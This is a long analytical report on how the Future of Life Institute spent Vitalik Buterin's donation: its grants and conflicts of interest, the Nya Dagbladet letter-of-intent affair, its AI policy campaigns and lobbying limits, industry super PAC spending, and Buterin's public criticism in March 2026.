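Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, later updated) estimates that Open Philanthropy, probably the field's largest funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. FLI gave outside recipients about $9 million that year, roughly a fifth as much. That was about a sixth of the two funders' combined total, and FLI's share of all AI safety philanthropy was smaller because there were other funders and FLI also gives to work on other subjects.

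FLI was a medium-sized funder in 2023 and 2024, though a $1 million grant can still matter a great deal to a research centre with a dozen staff. By the end of 2024, FLI had paid $20 million to outside recipients, only about 4 percent of what it raised from Buterin's tokens.

### What the institutional grants paid for

FLI's best-documented institutional grant is the $1 million it recommended in 2022 for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival. FLI says in its *2022 Grants* page that the money paid for a director's post for five years, and that the centre couldn't have recruited a director without it. Matthew Connelly, a historian, took the job in July 2023. The same page lists 24 publications from 2022, before Connelly became director, including papers on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions.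 Tallinn, one of FLI's five board members, co-founded the centre.

The other three grants in that group went to American institutions:

- $1 million to the Foresight Institute, mainly known for its interest in advanced technology, for a project called Existential Hope that builds a community around positive futures.
- $450,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for a hub that trains graduate students in AI policy.
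- $170,000 to a programme at the University of Southern California that advises film and television writers. FLI wanted it to cover nuclear weapons and irresponsible uses of AI, as well as futures in which people use AI well. It also helped run a screenwriting competition, which Oriana Schwindt won with a pilot about a murder in a small utopian town.

These grants were mostly for building up organisations and ideas. By 2024, more of the money was for policy and public debate. The Future of Life Institute lists these as highlights among the grants it approved that year.

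| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $1,850,000 | General support for a new association promoting research and policy |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1,500,000 | 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear, biological, military and cyber risks |
| The Elders | $294,160 | Campaign by former world leaders for long-term thinking |
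| Encode | $250,000 | General support for a youth group that campaigns on AI policy |
| Tarbell | $150,000 | Grants to journalists reporting on harms from AI |
| University of Virginia | $109,564 | Anton Korinek's research on the economics of advanced AI |

FLI paid the two largest grants in instalments. Its 2024 tax return shows payments of $1.5 million to the association and $750,000 to the scientists' federation, leaving $1.1 million to be paid in later years.

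The grant to Tarbell needs the most care because Tarbell funds reporting on AI companies and their lobbying, and FLI lobbies against those companies on many of the same questions. The grant may pay for good journalism that would not otherwise exist, but readers of that journalism should know that FLI helped fund it.

### From a call for proposals to a result

FLI also runs research grant competitions on subjects it chooses. In 2022 it opened a call for research on how a nuclear war would affect people far from the explosions, shortly after giving an award to eight people who had developed and publicised the theory of nuclear winter. According to this theory, burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, causing temperatures to fall and harvests to fail, and many more people might starve than die in the attacks.

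Each step depends on the one before. If only half as much soot reaches the upper atmosphere as a model assumes, the model will also overestimate the cooling and the number of deaths. FLI asked for studies of urban fires, smoke, agriculture and food systems, which cover most of these steps.

FLI was still paying for this research in 2024. It sent $619,861 for university projects through CAF America, a charity that helps American donors give abroad. Its $2.5 million payment to the Silicon Valley foundation also covered nuclear research. The grants to Encode, Tarbell and The Elders account for $694,160 of that payment if FLI paid them in full, so up to $1.8 million may have gone to nuclear research. The total for the year was between $0.6 million and $2.4 million, possibly a third of all FLI's grants. This is a substantial sum for a neglected subject, and funding it fits the broad list of risks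 in the roadmap that Buterin remembers receiving.

FLI has published results from two smaller calls. One was for research on how AI might affect the United Nations' development goals on poverty, health, energy and climate. FLI issued it because companies justify their race to build more powerful systems by promising that AI will end poverty or cure disease, although nobody knows how capable AI would need to be to do either. If existing or specialised systems could bring most of the benefits, the argument for taking risks with more powerful ones would be much weaker.

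FLI received more than 100 applications, most of them from the Global South. It chose ten applicants, gave each $15,000, and received papers on subjects such as maternal mortality, labour markets, and climate change education. FLI concluded that some of the most promising uses of AI get too little attention and money. That may well be true, but the evidence is thin, because $15,000 pays for a review or a small study, not a trial of whether an AI tool saves mothers' lives. FLI also chose the question because it doubted the companies' promises, and it selected the researchers, so its conclusion would be more persuasive if some of the papers had reached findings that FLI found inconvenient.

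The other call asked for designs for international institutions to govern advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. FLI funded six proposals from Europe, the United States and South America. One was for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. Others were for a Global AGI Agency and "Fair Trade AI".

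FLI's 2024 tax return lists two grants for this purpose, of $15,000 each, to the nonprofits Legal Priorities and Metagov. If the other four were the same size, the programme cost $90,000, and the two calls together would have cost $240,000, or about 3 percent of FLI's grants in 2024. The calls funded 16 projects, and FLI has put most of the papers online. It has not shown that any government has adopted one of the designs.

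A larger call in 2024 offered up to $4 million for projects to prevent AI from concentrating power in a few hands. The worry is that a company or government that controls the most capable systems could use them to replace the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation it now needs, and so escape the limits these people place on it. FLI did not mention this call in its 2024 annual report, so any awards probably came later.

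### The missing list for 2025 and 2026

FLI's audited grants rose to $26,723,738 in 2025, almost four times the 2024 figure and more than it had given to outsiders in the previous four years combined. The accounts (Future of Life Institute) don't name the recipients. FLI owed only $43,000 in promised grants at the end of the year, so it had already paid out nearly all the money.

Known commitments explain only a small part of the year's money. The remaining instalments from 2024 come to $1.1 million, and the call on concentrated power could account for another $4 million. FLI also ran a call named Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI, which closed on 4 February 2025. Unless this programme was very large, most of the money went to recipients that outsiders can't yet identify.

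The recipients' names matter because almost all of the 2023 total went to charities run by FLI's directors. Some evidence suggests that 2025 was different. FLI's note on related-party transactions lists the $45.2 million it received from Lightcone but no grants to Lightcone. Accounting rules require charities to disclose important transactions of this kind, so another large transfer to Lightcone is unlikely. If all $26.7 million went to outsiders, FLI became a major funder in 2025, which it had not been before.

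FLI's tax return for 2025 should settle the matter, because it must name every American organisation that received more than $5,000 from FLI. The return was due in mid-November 2026 with the usual extension, and FLI has to show it to anyone who asks. FLI's annual report for 2024 came out in May 2026, so at that pace the report for 2025 will appear in 2027. The new fellows are the only recipients FLI has announced for 2026.

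### The Improve the News Foundation

Improve the News is the largest operating charity connected to FLI to benefit from the gift. Max Tegmark is president of both organisations. The charity publishes a news service, now called Verity, that compares how outlets with different politics report the same story. It separates the facts all sides accept from the competing interpretations, so that busy readers can see more than one point of view.

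FLI gave it $3.25 million in 2021, $2.95 million in 2022 and $2.1 million in 2023. Adding Lightcone's $8 million brings the total to $16.3 million, which is not far below the roughly $20 million that went to all outside organisations in the same four years and is more than the estimated cost of all 26 fellowships.

Improve the News seems to depend completely on this money. Give Freely lists its 2022 revenue as $2,950,000, exactly what FLI gave it that year. Lucido's *Improve the News Foundation* lists revenue of $5.9 million for 2023 and assets of $3.4 million at the end of that year. FLI's grant and part of Lightcone's would account for all of the 2023 revenue.

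In 2022 Tegmark was the foundation's president and secretary, and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, was its treasurer. He worked there about two hours a week without pay, according to Civic Intelligence's *Max Tegmark*. The foundation had no salaried staff in the year for which Siviq gives details, apparently 2023. It spent $3,878,412 that year, including $926,051 on five contractors for software, project management, data and design. The remaining $3 million went to smaller contractors and other costs.

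There is a reasonable case for funding this work. Buterin recalled that FLI's roadmap included helping people find out what is true, and a service that compares rival accounts of the news fits that description better than most of what FLI has funded. Tegmark also wasn't enriching himself through a salary. Many founders give money to projects they run, and few people object when founders use their own money.

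FLI is a public charity, so how it approved the grants matters. If Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark had stepped aside, three of FLI's directors would have remained to decide on each grant, and just two of Lightcone's. All of them had worked with the couple for years. FLI hasn't published minutes or said who voted. An outside reviewer could have compared Improve the News with other projects that help people judge the news, and asked how many readers it reaches for its $16.3 million. FLI's description of the grant doesn't include a readership figure.

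Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Improve the News Foundation* (2024), published about three years after FLI paid the first $3.25 million, doesn't mention Tegmark's role at the foundation either. It describes the foundation's vision of "a world with less hate and more understanding" and labels the money general support. Lightcone's tax return lists Improve the News among the related organisations, so FLI's group disclosed the connection to the authorities, but a sentence on the grant page would have told ordinary readers too.

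### The Beneficial AI Foundation and Wise Ancestors

Tegmark is also president and treasurer of the Beneficial AI Foundation, which runs the technical fellowships with FLI. FLI made no direct grants to the foundation from 2021 to 2024. The foundation's money came from Lightcone, which gave it $1.89 million in 2023 and 2024.

Most of that must have arrived in 2023, because the foundation's revenue for 2024 was only $125,000, according to PlainCharity. Its assets fell by 41 percent in 2024 to $721,000, and it made two grants totalling $360,000, according to Grantable. These figures imply it spent about $635,000 that year. Its researchers have since worked on software that is mathematically proven correct, and in 2025 they helped publish a set of test problems for measuring how well AI can write such software. These proofs could make AI-written programs safer to use, so the work is close to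 FLI's purpose.

FLI also pays some of the foundation's payroll and other bills, for which the foundation owed it $163,034 at the end of 2025. A related organisation paid Tegmark $457,840 in 2024, but it doesn't seem to have been the foundation. Civic Intelligence lists no pay to him from the foundation and puts the $457,840 in a separate column, the same column it uses for his 2022 pay from FLI in its summary of Lightcone's return.

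Wise Ancestors collects and stores genetic material from threatened species in partnership with Indigenous communities. FLI gave $1,113,685 to launch it in 2022 and another $169,000 in 2024. In its 2025 accounts, FLI disclosed that its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on the Wise Ancestors board. It did not disclose when he joined, so he may not have been on the board when FLI made the first grant.

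It is harder to explain why FLI funded it. Conserving species is worthwhile but has little to do with FLI's stated mission of steering powerful technology away from large-scale risks. The $1.1 million grant was the largest that FLI highlighted for 2022, ahead of the one for Cambridge's research on existential risk. An outside applicant might have struggled to get funding for the same proposal.

### The grant to Nya Dagbladet's foundation

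FLI's worst publicity as a grantmaker came from a grant it never paid. In 2022 the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which shares its name with a Swedish far-right online newspaper, asked FLI to fund a media project. FLI liked the idea and sent the foundation a letter of intent for $100,000. Funders send such letters when they expect to make a grant. A letter of intent doesn't normally oblige the funder to pay, but the applicant can show it to others as a sign of support.

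FLI looked into the foundation more closely only afterwards, and in November it decided to reject the proposal. It had already told the foundation of its decision when Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, sent questions about the grant on 15 December. FLI replied the same day that it would not fund the project then or later. Expo published its story on 13 January 2023 with a headline containing Elon Musk's name and the words "pro-Nazi", and other outlets picked it up.

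This chronology comes mostly from FLI's official statement, which Tegmark posted on the EA Forum. He wrote that FLI had given the newspaper and its affiliates "zero funding and zero support of any kind", and that its leaders had made the decision well before any journalist asked. He objected to the use of Musk's name, since Musk had no say over grants. He also pointed out that the Swedish government had certified the foundation as a charity and given the newspaper $30,000 in 2021.

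FLI was right that no money was paid. It also had a point about Musk, though his foundation had given FLI $4 million as recently as 2021. In practice, Buterin's gift would have funded the grant, but he had no role in choosing it.

The rest of the defence was weaker. "Zero support of any kind" is hard to reconcile with the letter promising likely funding, and FLI did not mention that letter in its statement. The comparison with the Swedish government doesn't help much either, because a state that subsidises newspapers has to apply its rules equally to papers it dislikes, while a private funder can turn down anyone. FLI also asked readers not to confuse the foundation with the newspaper, then cited the newspaper's subsidy in the foundation's favour.

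Critics on the forum asked how FLI had come so close to funding the group. Tegmark grew up in Sweden, so language was no obstacle to checking its background. His brother had also written for Nya Dagbladet, raising suspicion that the connection had given the group an advantage. Tegmark replied that his brother had published some articles there but had never worked for the paper or received any money from it. This answers the charge that his brother stood to gain financially, but leaves open whether the connection made FLI less suspicious of the applicant than it should have been. Tegmark also said the statement was delayed because he had just returned from his mother's memorial service.

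On 16 January FLI added a paragraph calling Nazi, neo-Nazi and pro-Nazi groups "despicable". In its original statement, FLI had condemned racism and bigotry but also said that it "makes no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum, a poor choice of words for the occasion. It now expressed regret that it hadn't understood the organisation's history sooner. Three days later, Tegmark posted a longer set of questions and answers. The two main EA Forum threads about the affair drew 235 comments between them, while no other thread on the forum's page about FLI drew more than 55.

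FLI promised to improve its processes, "to reduce the risk of anything like this ever happening again". The obvious fix was to investigate applicants before sending them letters of intent rather than after. FLI may have done this, and it had a grants manager by October 2023, when it published its 2022 annual report. But it didn't mention the affair in that report, and it doesn't explain in its 2024 report or on its finances page how it now checks grant applicants.

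## Advocacy paid for by the endowment, and its critics, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is known mostly for its own work, though it has put far more of Buterin's money into grants. Since 2023 it has asked AI companies to pause, asked governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task), and bought advertising to win over the public.

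### What FLI spends on its own work

FLI had four employees at the end of 2021 and now says it has more than 35. The table shows its spending other than grants. The 2021 figures come from Intellispect and the later ones from FLI's audited accounts.

| Spending apart from grants | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | $206,836 | $2,588,551 | $3,563,277 |
| Marketing and communication | $209,782 | $960,938 | $1,861,938 |
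| Outside professionals, contracts and awards | $1,512,570 | $2,561,543 | $3,217,663 |
| Travel and events | $13,344 | $490,601 | $854,702 |
| Everything else | $601,995 | $516,848 | $638,853 |
| Total | $2,544,527 | $7,118,481 | $10,136,433 |

The total quadrupled in three years. Marketing grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly doubled. For 2022, which the table omits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported $6.3 million in programme and management costs. The total seems to have nearly doubled again in 2025, since FLI spent about $46 million and gave away $26.7 million of it, leaving about $19 million.

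Only part of the "other programs" line in FLI's accounts is advocacy. The line covers policy, media, events and research contracts, and came to $8.6 million in 2024. Contracts and awards made up $1.2 million of that, and some of this money paid for technical research. Advocacy programmes therefore cost at most about $7.4 million that year, plus a share of the overheads.

Salaries give some idea of FLI's priorities. In 2021 it paid $129,158 in wages to staff outside its board, and $124,136 of this went to its director of US and international policy, according to ProPublica. By 2024 FLI had a director of policy, a director of US policy and a director of communications. Their combined pay was about $608,000, including benefits.

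From 2021 to 2025, FLI's own work cost about $45 million in total, or roughly 8 percent of what it raised from Buterin's tokens.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. FLI wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't agree to one. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed. The leading developers ignored the letter, as Musk had predicted.

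Among the signatories, Musk feared human extinction, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus worried more about AI-generated propaganda. Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company, signed although he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, and they objected to how FLI used it. Mitchell said FLI had treated questionable ideas as settled and promoted priorities that suited its own supporters. In her view, only privileged people could ignore the harm AI was already doing.

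The letter must have been cheap, since it can account for only part of the less than $1 million that FLI spent on marketing in 2023. FLI had published its 2015 open letter on a far smaller budget, so it could probably have published this one without Buterin's gift. The gift mattered more afterward, because FLI had full-time policy staff to follow up the publicity. In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited FLI to give selected senators its views on AI regulation.

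### The EU's AI Act

FLI's best claim to have changed a law concerns the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their intended use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants, for example, and almost none for spam filters. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4 has no single intended use, so the draft would have left much of what its developer did unregulated. FLI campaigned for the Act to cover these models, and the final version does.

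This campaign also seems to have cost little. FLI gave The Future Society $120,000 for advocacy on the Act in 2021, and employing its own policy director, Mark Brakel, cost about $168,000 in 2022 and $183,000 in 2023. FLI had other costs, such as travel and junior staff, but its accounts show no sign that it spent millions on the Act.

It is hard to say how much credit FLI deserves. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating, and a law on AI that left out its most famous example would then have been difficult to defend. But FLI had raised the problem earlier, when few other people with money were paying attention. Being early probably mattered more than the size of the endowment, although FLI could hardly have kept paying for a European policy operation on its 2020 budget.

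### A statement and a report card

In October 2025 FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which goes much further than the pause letter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. The signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

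In a poll released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as fast as possible. The poll is decent evidence that few Americans favour a race, but weaker evidence that they support a ban, because people can easily agree with "provably safe" without weighing the possible drawbacks of a long ban, such as slower progress in medicine.

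FLI also publishes an AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the leading AI companies on how they handle risk. It began in December 2024, and FLI lists a summer 2026 edition among its recent projects. The index puts pressure on companies without a new law. It probably costs little, since it needs only a small staff and a panel of reviewers, but FLI's accounts don't list the cost separately.

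### The pro-human campaign of 2026

FLI ran a much larger campaign in 2026. It began with a private meeting in New Orleans of about 90 leaders from the left and the right, who didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), an article about the meeting, dates it to January 2025, but this appears to be a mistake for January 2026, because a copy of the declaration that came out of the meeting is dated 28 January 2026.

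FLI then launched Protect What's Human, a campaign with $8 million of advertising, according to *Strange Bedfellows*. That is more than four times FLI's marketing budget for 2024 and about four fifths of what it spent on its own activities that year. Of FLI's campaigns since 2023, this is the one it most clearly could not have afforded without Buterin's gift.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March. Its supporters want people to stay in charge of AI and companies to be accountable for the damage it does. They also want to prevent AI from concentrating power or eroding human relationships and liberty. Their demands include safety tests before companies release consumer products, a ban on superintelligence until developers can show it is safe, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

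The list of endorsers is unusually broad for American politics. It includes the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Most of these groups have members or causes of their own, so it would be unfair to call them a front for FLI. But FLI hasn't yet named the recipients of its 2025 grants, and that year it invited proposals for engaging different groups in society on AI. Once the names are public, it will be worth checking whether they include any endorsers.

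More than 700 public figures had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration by March, and more than a million people by September. The headline of Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) put the number in the millions. Ekō, an organisation that runs online petitions, helped collect signatures. Its petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), says the declaration's backers asked Ekō to help create the largest public campaign on AI in history. Signing requires a name, an email address and a country. A million signatures collected this way show that the message is popular with people who see it, but not how much they care about it compared with rent or healthcare.

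FLI also lists a Pro-Human Assembly among its projects for 2026. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies in March to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

These projects show how much FLI's message has changed. In November 2026 Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, criticised AI companies for selling "companions for children" and "replacement for workers" and for forcing data centres on unwilling communities (Kleinman 2026, *Statement*). In 2023 critics attacked FLI for neglecting present harms in favour of speculative ones, a complaint that would be hard to make now. Others, including Buterin, have instead objected that FLI has drifted from research on catastrophic risks into politics.

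### FLI's part in the MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026 FLI publicised a statement condemning Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and of using a reputation for safety to gain money and political influence. About 90 people signed it, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, two Nobel laureates and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

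FLI seems to have supported this statement rather than organised it. Three of its people signed: Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer. But the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit in San Francisco whose director, Dan Hendrycks, also signed. FLI's announcement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), also quotes a demand to "curb Anthropic's political influence" that doesn't appear in the text on the website. FLI may have been working from an earlier draft, a mistake it would have been less likely to make if it had written the final one.

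Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the companies on self-improving AI, although it had received the best overall grade, a C+, in FLI's safety index in the summer of 2025. Those positions are compatible, since a company can have better safety practices than its rivals and still do something FLI considers indefensible. FLI's announcement is weaker where it appeals to authority. Aguirre wrote that "most experts believe" people would lose control of AI systems that build their own successors, but FLI didn't cite a survey.

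Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic, is not among the signatories. The signatories do include Stephen Casper, who was in the first class of Buterin fellows and had some of his research funded by FLI. Another is Émile Torres, a philosopher who has for years accused FLI of wanting the same post-human future as the AI industry and objecting only to the risks of getting there.

### How much lobbying the law allows

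By default, a US charity may lobby as long as lobbying isn't a "substantial part" of what it does, but the law doesn't define "substantial". A charity can instead choose the *expenditure test*, which sets a dollar limit based on its total charitable spending, including grants.

| Yearly spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
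| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Next $15.5 million | 5% | $775,000 |
| Total at $17 million | | $1,000,000 |

The lobbying limit stops rising at $1 million, however large the charity. FLI's total spending of $17.4 million in 2024 was just enough to reach that maximum. Its 2020 budget allowed about $94,000 of lobbying, so Buterin's gift raised the limit more than tenfold. But as a share of FLI's spending, the limit fell from 20 percent in 2020 to less than 6 percent in 2024, and it is about 2 percent at FLI's 2025 level of spending.

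A charity that goes over its lobbying limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess. If its limit is $1 million and it spends $1.2 million, for example, it owes $50,000. It can lose its tax exemption if its lobbying spending over four years comes to more than 150 percent of the amount allowed. Charities report the four-year totals on the IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)*.

The law also caps *grassroots lobbying*, meaning appeals to the public, at a quarter of the total, or $250,000 for a charity of FLI's size. An $8 million advertising campaign can stay within that cap because the definition is narrow. An advertisement normally counts only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a side on it and urges people to act, for example by calling their senator. Advertisements warning parents about AI companions, open letters asking companies to pause and statements condemning Anthropic don't count. FLI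 can therefore lawfully spend many times more on changing public opinion than on lobbying over a particular bill.

FLI couldn't avoid the limit by having Lightcone or FLF lobby too. The tax code treats two charities as a group with a single limit when one has elected the test and the same directors control how the other acts on legislation.

FLI's reported lobbying spending is well below $1 million a year. Its filings through Dentons, a large law firm, total about $450,000 through March 2026, according to Congress Wiki, a website that compiles lobbying disclosures. Even if FLI had paid the whole amount in one year, it would have used less than half its allowance. That total leaves out a second firm, BG Advocacy of Los Angeles, which registered to lobby for FLI in February 2026, and FLI's own staff, who also talk to legislators. FLI reported no lobbying fees in 2021, but that line covers only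 outside lobbyists, so it would not include any lobbying by FLI's salaried policy director. Schedule C of FLI's returns should show the full cost and whether FLI has elected the expenditure test.

For FLI's early lobbying, from 2020 to 2022, ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists mostly spending and technology bills. One is the Supreme Court Security Funding Act, the bill Congress used to pass the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises computer chip factories and research. The list fits the profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* on InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative think tank. The profile describes FLI as asking for more federal money for AI safety research and for stronger voluntary guidelines on managing AI risks.

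### Whether FLI has a political arm

A charity like FLI is not allowed to support or oppose candidates. Many campaigning charities therefore set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which can lobby without limit and do some election work. None of the related organisations that received money from FLI or Lightcone between 2021 and 2024 appears to be a 501(c)(4) or a political action committee, which raises money for elections. FLI may have set one up since then, in which case Schedule R of its next return should list it.

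FLI does comment on elections. Two days after the November 2026 midterms, Kleinman said that "the pro-human movement is winning" and that voters had rebuked candidates who took money from Silicon Valley. His statement probably doesn't break the rule, since the voting was over and he named no candidate. However, he overstated the result. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but agreed that groups campaigning for AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done badly.

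### Politico's investigation and the charge of helping big companies

Few people outside FLI knew how large Buterin's gift was until Bordelon's Politico investigation in March 2024. By then FLI had published its pause letter, advised senators and helped shape the AI Act. The politicians it dealt with may not have known that one cryptocurrency donor had supplied nearly all its money.

Bordelon's comparison of FLI with the Brookings Institution reflected FLI's wealth more than its activity. In 2023 FLI spent $7.1 million on its own work. But a large reserve can influence people before anyone spends it, because officials know that a rich organisation will still be there in five years, and researchers who hope for a grant may hesitate to criticise it.

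Melanie Mitchell (no relation to Margaret Mitchell) objected more specifically that licensing could shield the leading AI companies from smaller competitors. If a licence required $5 million of safety testing, a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI would use 0.05% of its budget on the testing, while a start-up with $10 million would use half. The same argument applies to limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify. InfluenceWatch, citing Politico, summarises the critics' view that such limits would lock in the technology giants' advantage.

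The objection is a good argument against some kinds of regulation. Legislators can largely avoid the problem by applying the rules only to the most expensive models, which start-ups can't afford to train anyway. Open models are harder to regulate without hurting small companies, since they may depend on a powerful model that a large company releases, and a rule that stops the release hurts all of those companies.

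Events since 2024 have made it difficult to argue that FLI is deliberately serving the leading companies. A ban on superintelligence would hurt those companies most, because they are trying to build it, and FLI has now condemned one of them by name. But Mitchell's argument doesn't depend on FLI's motives. If Congress rejected the ban and passed only a licensing system, FLI could end up helping the companies it opposes.

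### What opponents spend

FLI has answered complaints about its influence by pointing to technology companies, which lobby on a much larger scale. The comparison was fair in 2024 and has become stronger since. In *Generative Influence*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen reports that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in Washington in 2025. The number had risen by 168 percent in three years, which implies about 1,300 in 2022. Many of them worked for hospitals, universities or unions, so they can't all be counted as FLI's opponents. But the $450,000 total in FLI's Dentons filings is still small for a field of this size.

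The AI industry has also begun spending heavily on elections. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a *super PAC*, which is a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also a spokesman for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had spent $10 million against one Senate candidate in California. Part of Leading the Future's job was to counter the case for regulation made by researchers such as Hinton.

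Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. That is nearly three times what FLI had spent on its own work in five years. The OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million. The group wants a single federal law to prevent states from passing their own, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who supports regulation.

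Even without FLI, supporters of regulation would have had a well-funded voice in the 2026 elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First Action, a separate group that campaigns for AI safeguards through several political action committees, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending.

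Industry groups dispute that they are the better-funded side. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a report on a network of donors around Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. The New York Post used the report in an article that quoted the director of Build American AI, an industry-backed group, attacking "AI doomerism". According to the Post, the network had given more than $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations such as FLI. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary, called the Post's article deceptive. The description is misleading in FLI's case, because Open Philanthropy has given it $1.9 million in total, less than half a percent of what Buterin's gift brought in.

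### Has one gift distorted the debate?

Public Citizen found that lobbying on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose sharply only in 2023. For the first two years after the gift, FLI was one of few organisations that could pay people to work full-time on the risks of advanced AI, and European lawmakers were listening to it before most companies had reason to worry. A few hundred thousand dollars could achieve a lot then. By 2026, even an $8 million campaign was small compared with what the super PACs were spending.

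FLI used the money to hire more than 30 people and buy a lot of advertising. These are the effects easiest to trace to the money, but they are also the weakest evidence of political power. Nobody has published a study of whether the advertising changed any minds, and American opinion might have turned against AI companies anyway, given what people were reading about jobs, children and data centres. The EU campaign probably achieved more for much less money. The two famous open letters owed most of their impact to the people who signed them.

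FLI's grants may have had more influence than its own campaigns. A legislator could hear from a professor, a youth activist and a reporter without knowing that FLI had funded all three. This can make support for a policy look more independent than it is, though it isn't dishonest, and AI companies also fund academics and think tanks.

Comparisons of spending don't answer a further objection. A membership organisation loses income when it loses its members' trust, but FLI's five directors can keep campaigning for years on money from a donor who has no say in what they do. FLI presents this as independence, and it does protect the institute from pressure by rich donors and companies. But it also means that FLI hardly needs the public's money, and FLI received almost none in the year before a million people signed its declaration.

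## March 2026: Buterin distances himself from the institute

Buterin had kept no say over the money he gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI), so when he came to dislike how FLI was using it, he could only complain. He did so privately on "several occasions", according to Malwa, and then publicly on 13 March 2026, in a long post on X. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reproduces the opening lines, in which he wrote that people kept bringing up the donation and "connecting me to various policy actions that they take".

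### What he objected to

Buterin wrote that FLI had pitched him a programme covering all the major existential risks, then went through "an internal pivot" and made cultural and political action its main method. He thought this was dangerous, writing that coordinated political campaigns backed by "big money pools" can easily have unintended results. He feared that they could cause a backlash and produce solutions that are both authoritarian and easy to get around.

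Buterin gave biosafety as an example, saying FLI mainly wanted AI models and DNA synthesis machines to refuse dangerous requests, safeguards he considered "very fragile". He also complained that governments usually exempt their national security agencies from rules on dangerous technology, though these agencies are often a source of the danger, for example through leaks from government laboratories. He warned that AI safety could lose credibility around the world if people associate it with one company's or country's attempt to dominate the technology, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026).

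Parts of the post were friendly. Buterin wished FLI well and welcomed its research on how to stop AI from concentrating power. He also praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration for uniting conservatives, progressives and libertarians in America, Europe and China. (That is generous, since its best-known endorsing organisations are American.)

His praise for the declaration makes his position less clear. FLI promoted the same message with $8 million of advertising, which is cultural and political action with a big pool of money. The declaration also calls for a ban on superintelligence, which only governments could enforce. So Buterin seems to object to campaigns for restrictions that would leave a few companies or agencies with more power than everyone else, rather than to campaigning as such.

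News reports from the day of the post don't include a response from FLI. Buterin said FLI's reasoning is that artificial general intelligence is approaching quickly and that FLI has to act aggressively to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies.

### Did FLI change course?

FLI did cultural and political work long before it met Buterin. Its 2015 open letter, the film *Slaughterbots* and its 2018 letter against autonomous weapons were all meant to influence public opinion or governments. In May 2021, FLI was publicly known mostly for this kind of work.

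Buterin is right, on the whole, that FLI's emphasis shifted. Its spending on marketing and communication rose from about $210,000 in 2021 to $1.9 million in 2024, before the much larger campaign of 2026, and nearly all its campaigns since 2023 have been about AI.

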